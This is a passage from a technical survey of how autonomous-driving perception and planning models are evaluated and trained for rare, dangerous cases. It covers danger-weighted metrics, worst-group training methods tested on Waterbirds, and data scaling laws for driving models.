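The detector missed 87.3% of the pedestrians in the selected frames. It missed 95.5% in 200 random frames, so the supposedly harder set had the lower miss rate. The reason is that most of the tags came from the detector's own boxes. A frame in which it found nobody could not receive a tag for small, crowded or hidden pedestrians, and so the selection tended to leave out the frames where it failed completely. (The detector was also a very small one, so neither figure says much about production vehicles.)

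In the main result, the share of frames with a "critical failure" rose from 34.0% in the random set to 98.5% in the selected set, mostly because selection excluded frames that by definition could not count as failures. A frame counts if its risk score is above zero and the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 had a score of zero, so a random set could reach only 36.6% on average. About 93% of the frames that could count in the random set must therefore have contained a miss.

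Neither the 87.3% nor the 98.5% estimates how often the detector would fail in use, because the testers chose how often each condition appeared in the stress test. An operational failure rate weights each condition by how often the vehicle meets it. If 1% of frames in ordinary driving have glare, and a detector fails on 40% of those frames and 2% of the rest, its operational failure rate is 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.4%. On a test set where 80% of frames have glare, the same detector fails on 32.4% of frames.

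Testers can correct for this skew if they know how likely each frame was to be selected. RISC selects only the highest-scoring frames, so low-scoring frames had no chance of selection, and reweighting the selected frames cannot recover the rate for all 1,000. Hüger therefore calls the figures "audit-yield diagnostics", meaning that they measure how many failures the testers found for their effort.

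The coverage report may be the most useful part of the protocol. The selection included both of the night frames among the 1,000 but none of the three glare frames. Glare has a weight of 0.11, and there were only 200 places for the 249 frames with small or distant pedestrians, which have a weight of 0.15. Hüger suggests quotas for each condition, which would prevent the selection from leaving one out.

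### One score for everything

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) combines everything into a single number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the opposite of Kaul and colleagues' approach. Its metric simplifies an earlier one from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) and adds lane detection.

Each object has a criticality, calculated mostly from time to collision, which is close to 1 when a collision is 1 second away and close to 0 at 4 seconds. It also has a severity, based on statistical models of injuries in real accidents. The weight of a miss is the object's criticality times its severity. The object score is 1 minus a ratio. The numerator is the sum of these weights, with the largest counted 16 times and the second largest 4 times. The denominator is the same sum calculated with criticalities.

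Suppose a detector misses one object with criticality 1 and severity 0.9 and finds nine others with criticality 0.1, which add nothing to the numerator. The score is 1 − 14.4/17.2, or 0.16, although recall is 90%. A formula then combines this score with the lane score, giving more weight to the lower of the two. Perfect object detection with a lane score of 0 gives a combined score of 0.13, before a final adjustment for missed objects in or beside the lane.

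In the paper's main example, a detector misses a car approaching from the left. Over 28 frames the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the collision nears, while the F1 score, an average of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. The example shows that the formula behaves as intended, but not that the object score predicts accidents, because the crashes were simulated and the misses were created with a statistical model of a sensor.

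EPSM accounts for injury, which the effort scores leave out. Braking at 5 m/s² gets the same effort score whether the vehicle is braking for a child or a lorry. However, an EPSM value of 0.55 could result from a missed pedestrian or a badly placed lane line, and an engineer has to separate the score into its components to find out which.

### Do these scores measure danger?

All of these measures depend on assumptions about how things move, and for pedestrians the choice of assumption can decide the result. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, tested several measures on simulated traffic. Time to collision flagged only 2.9% of the pedestrians labelled critical, because someone about to turn into the road isn't yet on a collision course. Time to accident flagged 97%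 of them, but only 9% of the pedestrians it flagged were labelled critical. The labels came from existing measures and from assumptions about where each road user could go, so even a perfect match would only show that a measure's assumptions agreed with those behind the labels.

The danger of a detection error also depends on what the vehicle is about to do. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposed scoring detections by how much they change the planner's output. People shown the results agreed with this metric more often than with the standard ones.

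Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use the same idea while the vehicle is driving. Their system places an imaginary object at many positions and checks whether it would change the planner's action. It then examines at high resolution only the positions where it would, along with the detections that led to the current action. Depending on the dataset, the system found 41% to 75% of the objects that required braking and that a first low-resolution pass had missed. Regions chosen for a straight path worked less well when the planner followed a curved one, so a danger score calculated for one planner may not carry over to another.

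Ordinary average precision also appears to predict collisions well. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) connected 16 detectors to the same planner and had each drive in a simulator. The correlation with the number of collisions was 0.903 for average precision and only 0.65 to 0.77 for two planner-based scores. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation for average precision to 0.955. With 16 detectors, however, a correlation of 0.903 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.97, and the study used only one planner. The detectors also varied in overall quality, and a better detector tends to be better at everything. Danger weighting matters more when two detectors have similar averages but fail in different places, and this experiment did not isolate that case.

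Developers can game a danger score like any other score. A developer who reports only the phantom score can improve it by raising the confidence threshold. Kaul and colleagues used one threshold for all three systems and recommend plotting effort against recall instead. Their tracking rule leaves another loophole. A phantom that lasts 10 seconds at 0.5 m/s² scores 5 m/s and is critical, but if it flickers and becomes five separate 2-second tracks, each scores 1 m/s and none is critical.

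No weight helps with a situation that is missing from the data. The nuScenes dataset has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, and its validation set has 150 of them, or 50 minutes of driving. An event that happens once in 100 hours would have less than a 1% chance of appearing in 50 minutes chosen at random. Caesar and colleagues picked the scenes by hand to include unusual and dangerous situations. This improves the odds, but it also means that the share of errors rated safe on nuScenes is not the share on ordinary roads. The benchmark also scores only 10 of the dataset's 23 labeled object classes. A coverage report like Hüger's can expose such gaps if somebody has named the condition and can detect it. Hüger had to drop one condition generated by a language model, pedestrians at crossings, because no simple signal could identify those frames reliably.

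## Training for the worst group: the Waterbirds experiments

The danger scores change how testers judge a detector after training. Developers can also change the training itself, so that it lowers the loss on the worst group of examples instead of the average loss. The standard test case for this is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds.

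The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. The background is either water (sea or lake) or land (forest), and in 95% of the training images it matches the type of bird.

| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

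The background is a shortcut, like the chest drain in the X-ray studies. A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of images like these and wrong on every mismatched bird. In the held-out data, the team put half of each bird type on each background so that there would be enough mismatched birds to measure accuracy on them. They calculated average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set.

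### Minimising the largest group loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all 4,795 images. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) computes the average loss within each group and minimises the largest of these averages:

minimise over θ: max over g of (average loss on group g),

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The average loss over any mixture of the groups cannot exceed the largest group loss, so a low value protects against any change in the mixture. The same holds for accuracy. A network that gets 90% right on its worst group gets at least 90% right on any mixture of the four, provided that the images within each group stay similar.

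Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which trained on whichever group was currently worst, was unstable. Their algorithm gives each group a weight q and changes the weights gradually. The weights start equal and sum to 1, and the algorithm then repeats four steps.

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and then an image from that group.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on the image and multiply the group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where η sets how fast the weights change.
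3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on this image, by the learning rate times the group's weight times the gradient.

Suppose η is 0.5 and the four weights start at 0.25. The algorithm first picks a waterbird on land, and the loss is 2. The group's weight rises to 0.25 × e¹ = 0.680, so the four weights sum to 1.430. Dividing each weight by this sum gives waterbirds on land a weight of 0.475 and each of the other groups 0.175. The parameters then move by 0.475 times the gradient times the learning rate.

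The algorithm next picks a landbird on land, with a loss of 0.1. That group's weight rises from 0.175 to 0.175 × e^0.05 = 0.184, and the four weights now sum to 1.009. Dividing by that sum gives weights of 0.182 for landbirds on land, 0.471 for waterbirds on land and 0.173 for each of the other two groups. The algorithm then multiplies the example's gradient by only 0.182. Over many steps, groups with high losses gain weight until their losses fall. If every loss is close to zero, however, e^(ηℓ) is close to 1 and the gradients are tiny, so neither the weights nor the parameters change much.

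### Perfect training accuracy, poor held-out accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with both objectives and varied the regularisation, meaning any method that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. In one variant they penalised large parameters 10,000 times more strongly than usual. In another they stopped training after one pass through the data instead of 300. The table gives accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent.

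| Regularisation | Training | Worst group, training data | Average, test data | Worst group, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 100.0 | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 100.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty | Ordinary | 35.7 | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 97.5 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | Ordinary | 7.1 | 93.8 | 6.7 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 74.2 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

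With standard regularisation, both networks classify every training image correctly. The loss is practically zero in all four groups, so group DRO, which minimises the largest group loss, has nothing left to correct. Yet the ordinary network gets 40% of its worst group wrong on new images. A network with millions of parameters can memorise 56 pictures of waterbirds on land without learning what such birds have in common.

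Training convergence is therefore weak evidence of reliability, even when developers check it group by group. A model could reach 100% training accuracy in every group and still be unreliable. Developers can detect this only by testing the model on held-out data from the rare group.

Under standard regularisation, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points, perhaps because the group weights affect which of many perfect fits the network ends up with. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men are the rare group, networks trained with and without it both scored 41.1% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement under standard regularisation, which matches their CelebA results but not their Waterbirds results.

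Strong regularisation stops the network from fitting every training example, so the choice of objective affects which groups it fits well. Ordinary training then fits the rare group poorly, and worst-group test accuracy falls from 60.0% to 21.3%. Group DRO keeps training accuracy on the rare group high, and most of that accuracy carries over to new images.

Some gap between training and test accuracy remains, and it is larger for small groups. In the strongly penalised group DRO network, it was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. The team therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. After a wider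 search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% on the worst group, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training.

### Balancing the data

A simpler approach is to fix the group weights in advance, for example by drawing training examples from each group equally often. When Sagawa and colleagues did this on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, not far below group DRO. They also tested it on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether the second sentence follows from the first. In this task, a model can use words like "never" as a shortcut to the answer "contradiction". Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 64.8% with equal sampling, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

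Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, also tried subsampling, which randomly discards images until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. The network trained on them still had a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 87.6% for reweighting and 87.1% for group DRO. These differences are within the spread between runs, but subsampling was about seven times faster than group DRO.

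Across four datasets, subsampling averaged 78.8% and group DRO averaged 80.5%. All of that difference comes from MultiNLI, where group DRO led by 9 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the shortcut in MultiNLI is mild, since few sentences contain the negation words, and that removing it by balancing discards too much data.

Subsampling also depends less on when training stops. Without strong regularisation, worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by 1.5 for subsampling. This has a proven explanation for linear classifiers that can separate the classes perfectly. Unregularised training on logarithmic loss converges to the boundary with the widest margin to the nearest examples, and reweighting the examples does not move that boundary, but removing some can. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*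 (2022) also proves, for one type of linear classifier and heavy-tailed data, that cutting all groups to the same size can lower worst-group error. Neither result covers deep networks, although the experiments are consistent with both.

Sagawa and colleagues reported that ordinary training scored 63.7% on the worst group of Waterbirds, but Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5%. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and kept the network that did best on the worst group of a validation set (held-out data used to choose settings). Much of the apparent advantage of robust training on this dataset may therefore come from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline.

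### Using the loss in place of group labels

Group DRO and group balancing require a group label for every training image. Other methods assume that images with a high loss probably come from a group the model handles badly.

Focal loss, from Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, multiplies the logarithmic loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer:

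focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p,

where p is the probability given to the right answer and the developer chooses γ. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, and one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%. The harder example's loss goes from 22 times to about 1,770 times the easier one's. Lin and colleagues designed this for detectors that examine huge numbers of image locations, nearly all of them empty background. Their detector, RetinaNet, was more accurate than all earlier ones.

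A shortcut is a different problem. Once a network has memorised a waterbird on land, p is close to 1 and focal loss practically ignores that image, so training has as little left to correct as with group DRO. Difficult images are not necessarily the useful ones either, as the lidar study at Waymo also found. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compared ways of choosing a small training set from Waterbirds. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, and random selection with a larger share of mismatched birds gave 63.7%. With the same group shares, choosing difficult images gave 52.2% and choosing easy ones 64.0%. (This experiment selected data and did not use focal loss, so it is only indirect evidence.)

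Training on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) minimises the average loss over the fraction τ of examples with the highest loss. The average loss of any group that makes up at least τ of the data cannot exceed the CVaR, so a low CVaR means a low average loss for every such group, even if nobody has identified the groups. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) compared CVaR training with their own three-step method in *Just Train Twice*.

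1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. List the training images that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network on all the images, with those on the list repeated many times.

The table gives average and worst-group test accuracy in per cent. The row for group DRO repeats the results of Sagawa and colleagues.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst |
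|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3 | 72.6 | 95.6 | 47.2 |
| CVaR training | 96.0 | 75.9 | 82.5 | 64.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

CVaR training lags because the set of images with the highest losses is mixed and keeps changing. The best τ on Waterbirds was 0.2, which selects about 960 images. The 56 waterbirds on land could make up at most 6% of these, and at some points in training only about a fifth of the 56 were included. The list in Just Train Twice contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and they made up 19% of the list. Keeping the list fixed also seems to matter. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when Liu and colleagues redrew the list every 10 passes through the data, and 88.6% when they redrew it every 50.

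Replacing each image on the list with a random image from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the method seems to work as a rough form of group balancing. The method also needs a first network that has not converged, because a network that fits every training image leaves the list empty.

Other teams have had mixed results with these methods. Idrissi and colleagues put the same effort into tuning each method and measured 85.6% on Waterbirds for Just Train Twice and 85.5% for ordinary training. CVaR training did better in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), with 73.1% against 64.9% for ordinary training, and 58.0% against 46.4% when the training set contained no mismatched birds.

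### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network can learn to recognise birds but still give too much weight to the background. A network they trained in the ordinary way scored 73.8% on its worst group, and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. The same change raised the score of a network trained without any mismatched birds from 38.4% to 94%.

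The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. In a method they call deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues keep the earlier layers fixed and refit only these weights, using a small held-out set with equally many images from each group. Refitting on the original training images works much less well, probably because the network already classifies all of those correctly.

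*SAGE* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% and an average accuracy of 93.3% for this method on Waterbirds, slightly better than group DRO on both measures. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy is 88.3%. Researchers still build on the idea. *HSFM* (2026), for example, also leaves the earlier layers unchanged and adapts only the final step.

The method cannot recover something that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the earlier layers did not carry enough information about the vehicle. The method may also work less well on medical data than on Waterbirds. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested it on realistic medical data and concluded that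 it can improve results for the worst group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

### Labels in the validation set

Most methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings for Just Train Twice by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues tested seven methods and found that each had an average drop of 10 to 24 points across four datasets. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

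The Waterbirds validation set is also unusually helpful for tuning because it is balanced. If its 1,199 images were as skewed as the training set, only 14 would show waterbirds on land, but it has about ten times that many. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that developers would normally split off part of their skewed training data for validation, which would make tuning noisier. When Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to a twentieth of its size, about 60 images, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%.

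Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets for *Change is Hard*, and found a partial substitute that needs no group labels. Choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well. On Waterbirds, this means judging each model by its accuracy on all waterbirds or on all landbirds, whichever is lower. However, the balanced backgrounds in the validation set make a weak group easier to detect this way. If a network gets 96% of waterbirds right on water and 60% on land, its accuracy on all waterbirds is 78% when the backgrounds are balanced but 94% when only one waterbird in twenty is on land.

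Developers also cannot rely on methods that predict accuracy from unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail on datasets where groups arise from a strong shortcut.

Group DRO can help even when the group labels are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex in CelebA with one for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO then reached 78.9% accuracy on the original worst group, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. But someone had to suspect a shortcut related to sex to choose the lipstick label. Likewise, this method could not have protected patients with untreated pneumothorax before a radiologist noticed the chest drains.

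### Newer models and more realistic data

Many recent papers still test on the same datasets with the same networks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a language model from 2018, for text. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses five datasets, of which only the skin-lesion photographs come from a safety-critical field.

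Some evidence comes from larger models. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) applied a new pre-training method to CLIP and SigLIP2, which learn from images paired with text. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed above 90% even when the training data for the task contained no mismatched birds. However, the method aims to make models ignore backgrounds, and its developers knew that the background was the shortcut.

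The gains also depend on the dataset. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that a method called MAPLE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.7% on Waterbirds but only 64.1% on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Simple group reweighting reached 72.0% on CivilComments. Yang and colleagues, whose datasets include chest X-rays, found that existing methods help with only some kinds of change in the mix of groups.

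The makeup of a group can also change between training and testing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species appeared among the mismatched birds, and most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. Group DRO protects against new mixtures of known groups, but not against changes within a group, such as when the waterbirds on land are gulls in training and pelicans in testing.

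### What the average gives up

On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% and lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. Sampling equally from each group gave 88.0% on the worst group and 95.1% on average, so group DRO was 3.4 points better on the worst group and 1.6 points worse on average. On CelebA, average accuracy fell further, by 7.6 points with Just Train Twice and by 13 with CVaR training.

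Yang and colleagues also found that higher worst-group accuracy tends to come with lower worst-case precision. A model that finds more of the rare cases may therefore raise more false alarms.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful each error is. In 10,000 pictures with the same mix as the training set, the average accuracies imply about 300 errors for ordinary training and 650 for group DRO. Errors on the 117 pictures of waterbirds on land fall from about 42 to 10 or fewer. If only those errors do extra harm, each must be roughly ten times as harmful as any other for group DRO to do less harm overall. Missing an untreated pneumothorax could easily be that much more harmful than missing one that already has a drain.

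## Driving models trained on ever more data

Group balancing and group DRO make better use of the rare examples that developers already have. A company with a fleet of cars can also keep recording until it has many examples of even rare situations. Whether this works depends on how fast errors fall as the data grow, and on whether errors in rare situations fall too.

Most of the driving models discussed here learn by imitation. Engineers record what human drivers did and train a network to do the same in the same circumstances. To measure the value of more data, they train the network on larger and larger sets and plot its learning curve. Many learning curves follow a power law,

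error = β × x^c,

where x is the amount of data, β is a constant and c is a negative exponent. Each doubling of the data then cuts the error by the same percentage, which is 29% for c = −0.5 but only 7% for c = −0.1.

### From 16 to 8,192 hours

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study at the chip maker NVIDIA, measured how a driving model's performance changes with the amount of training data. The model is "end-to-end", meaning that a single network turns camera images into a planned path. It receives an image from the front camera, the car's current motion and a command such as "turn", and predicts where the human driver took the car over the next 3 seconds. The team trained it on ten datasets ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, each twice the size of the one before. The recordings came from more than ten countries, and the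 test areas did not overlap with the training areas.

Their main measure was the final displacement error, the average distance between the predicted and actual positions after 3 seconds. It was 0.936 metres with 4,096 hours of training data and 0.912 metres with 8,192. A plain power law did not fit the results well, so the team added a floor ε, an error that would remain even with unlimited data:

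error = ε + β × x^c.

With the errors scaled so that the largest is 1, the fit gave ε = 0.543, β = 1.358 and c = −0.396. Each doubling of the data therefore removes 24% of the error above the floor, ε. But at 8,192 hours, only 0.038 of the total error of 0.581 is above the floor. According to this curve, further data could reduce the error by at most about 6.6%.

The table shows the team's estimates of how much extra driving various improvements would take, along with what they amount to in distance.

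| Improvement | Reduction in error | Extra driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 mm | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | 27 mm | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | 46 mm | about 273,000 hours |

The amount of data needed rises so steeply because each step brings the error closer to the minimum that the curve approaches. These estimates may be too low, because the curve fitted to the eight smaller datasets implied that 4,793 hours of data would be enough to reach the error that actually took 8,192 hours.

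The floor is uncertain. A fit to the five smallest datasets had no floor and an exponent of −0.127, while adding the sixth dataset gave a floor of 0.79 metres and an exponent of −0.33. The floor also depends on the model. A network with an image encoder of 24.3 million parameters needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the best error of the network with an 11.2-million-parameter encoder. A learning curve can therefore flatten because the model is too small, even if a larger model could still learn more from the data.

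### Different manoeuvres, different curves

About 92% of the recorded driving was lane keeping, 5% was turns and 3% was lane changes. With all 8,192 hours, the final displacement error was 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 for lane changes and 1.73 for turns. Lane keeping also improved fastest with more data, with an exponent of −0.413 compared with −0.348 for lane changes. The results for turns fit a curve of a different shape, which began to level off at the largest sizes.

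The average error mostly reflects lane keeping, so it can hide progress on other manoeuvres. When Naumann and colleagues added two side cameras, the overall error hardly changed, but the error for turns and lane changes fell by 4% to 5% on the 512-hour dataset.

Turns and lane changes are still everyday manoeuvres. The study left out what it calls corner cases because finding them would have required definitions, extra labels and a way of detecting unfamiliar inputs. They would also have barely affected its main measure, an average over all test cases.

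### Letting the model drive

Displacement error is an open-loop measure, which means that the model's predictions do not affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, and its actions help determine its next input. A small mistake can then take the car to a position that no human driver in the training data reached, so the data do not show how to recover. Researchers call this covariate shift.

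Naumann and colleagues tested their models in a simulator on two motorway scenarios with little traffic. As the training set grew to 256 hours, the car drove farther on average before leaving the drivable area, but with more data the average stayed at about 1 kilometre. Open-loop error kept falling as the training set grew to 32 times that size. Making the training images look more like the simulator's did not help, and neither did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path.

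Waymo reported more encouraging results in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models receive the positions and recent movements of road users, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights, but not camera images. They predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. The team trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, varying the amount of computation by a factor of more than 100. They increased model size and data together, and estimate that ten times as much computation is best used to train a model about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples.

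The team then briefly retrained the models to plan a path for the car itself and ran them in simulated scenarios of 30 seconds, chosen to be interesting and varied. The number of failed scenarios fell roughly as

failures = a × C^b + K,

where C is the computation used in training, b is negative and K is a constant number of failures that more computation does not remove.

A scenario counted as a failure if the car collided, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The number of failures can therefore fall because the car hesitates less, even if it collides as often as before. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a power law for failures. They are unsure what causes the similar constants in their other curves, and suggest that the limited data, overlapping training examples and simplified inputs all contribute.

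They suggest that earlier studies found little connection between open-loop and closed-loop results because the models compared differed in many ways at once. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the NVIDIA team saw a plateau when it changed only the amount of data. The NVIDIA model was tested on only two scenarios, and it may have been held back by training on real images and then driving from simulated ones. But another large study, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), also found that open-loop error followed a power law while closed-loop driving showed a different pattern.

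### Does a smaller displacement mean safer driving?

A path half a metre to the left of the human driver's may be harmless on an empty road but dangerous next to a cyclist. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well displacement error reflects this difference in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* In 151 scenes from a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult driving situations, they compared the paths proposed by three planners with the human driver's. For each scene, annotators judged whether each planner's path added a threat that the driver's path did not. They then sorted the threats into 32 types based on California's official driver handbook.

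| Planner | Average displacement over 5 seconds | Paths that added any threat | Paths that added a collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

The planner with the lowest displacement error added threats most often, and the one with the highest error added them least often. With 151 scenes, the gap of 14 percentage points between Poutine and RAP is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between VMA and RAP amounts to only about three scenes. The "any threat" column also includes poor-quality driving that might never cause a crash. (VMA is the team's own planner, and they had to rebuild Poutine because its developers had not released it.)

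Displacement error is still informative within a single planner, where larger deviations tended to be more dangerous. NVIDIA's curve only covers errors up to 3 seconds, but errors measured over 5 seconds tracked threats better than errors averaged over 3 seconds, because some mistakes only become visible once the car has committed to entering a junction or a lane.

The threat labels depend on human judgement. Three researchers from the project agreed with one another fairly well, but two outside annotators, who had less training in the task, were less consistent. The study compared finished planners without varying their training data, so it cannot show whether more data would have removed the threats.

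In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation model on datasets ranging from 100 to about 80,000 driving scenes. Its closed-loop results improved, then levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. To find out what the model had learned about other traffic, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal values as input, to estimate where nearby vehicles would be 1 to 4 seconds later.

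With more data, the network became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but it did not fully learn to single out those about to come dangerously close. In episodes that ended in a collision, the probe's signal near the car became strong only in the last second. This partly reflects how the team chose the episodes, because the car would have been less likely to collide with a vehicle that the network detected earlier. When the researchers altered the network's internal prediction for another vehicle, the car's planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases. The network could therefore often use such predictions, which suggests that earlier and more accurate ones would make it safer.

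### Why rare situations may need far more data

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that collecting more data is an extremely slow way to learn rare situations. Both work for Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and their post leads up to the company's own remedy. They base the argument on a small artificial network that learns to choose between two labels.

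In 90% of training steps, the network is trained on a common type of input for which both labels are equally correct, and the recorded label is chosen at random with equal probability. These inputs represent situations where a driver could safely do either of two things but the recording shows only one. The other 10% of steps are divided among many rare situations, each with a single correct label. To learn a rare situation, the network has to adjust its weights along one particular direction in a d-dimensional space.

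1. In T steps, a situation with probability p appears about pT times. Each appearance moves the weights the same way along that direction, so the useful signal grows in proportion to pT.
2. The common examples also move the weights. Because their labels are random, these movements have no consistent direction, and they continue even after the network has learned that the odds are 50 to 50. Only about 1/√d of each movement falls along the direction that matters for the rare situation.
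3. Random movements partly cancel out. After T steps their sum is typically proportional to √T, as in a random walk, so the noise along the relevant direction is about √(T/d).
4. The ratio of signal to noise is pT divided by √(T/d), which equals p√(Td). For the signal to match the noise, this must be about 1, which requires

T ≈ 1/(d p²).

If d is 1,000 and p is one in a million, this comes to a billion steps, by which time the situation has appeared about 1,000 times. A situation ten times rarer would take 100 times as many steps.

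With or without noise, a situation must appear in training at least once, which takes about 1/p steps, or a million in this example. The noise limit is stricter than this only when p is smaller than 1/d, so with d = 1,000 it makes no difference for situations more common than one in a thousand.

### From one situation to a learning curve

To turn this into a learning curve, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the rare situations follow a Zipf distribution. If they are ranked from most to least common, the situation at rank i has a probability proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1 and a smaller β means a heavier tail. (This β has nothing to do with the one in NVIDIA's curve.)

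Suppose that after T steps the network has learned every situation up to rank i and none beyond it. The remaining error ε is the total probability of the situations it has not learned, which is proportional to i^(1−β). With β = 1.25, ε is proportional to i^(−0.25).

- The error ε is proportional to i^(−0.25), so i is proportional to ε^(−4).
- The probability p at rank i is proportional to i^(−1.25), and therefore to ε^5.
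- The number of steps T is proportional to 1/p², and therefore to ε^(−10).

Inverting the last line shows that the error falls as T^(−0.1). For other values of β, the exponent is −(β − 1)/(2β), which is −0.25 when β = 2.

If seeing each situation once were enough, T would be proportional to 1/p, or ε^(−5), and the error would fall as T^(−0.2). *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) gives the same rate for a learner without this noise. The table shows how much more data each rate requires and includes, for comparison, the 1/T rate that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call classical.

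| Error falls as | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| T^(−1) | 2 times | 10 times |
| T^(−0.2) | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| T^(−0.1) | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

The heavy tail alone reduces the exponent from 1 to 0.2, and the noise then halves it. So less ambiguous labels would at best bring the rate back to T^(−0.2), which is still far too slow for a developer who needs to cut errors a thousandfold.

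### What the result depends on

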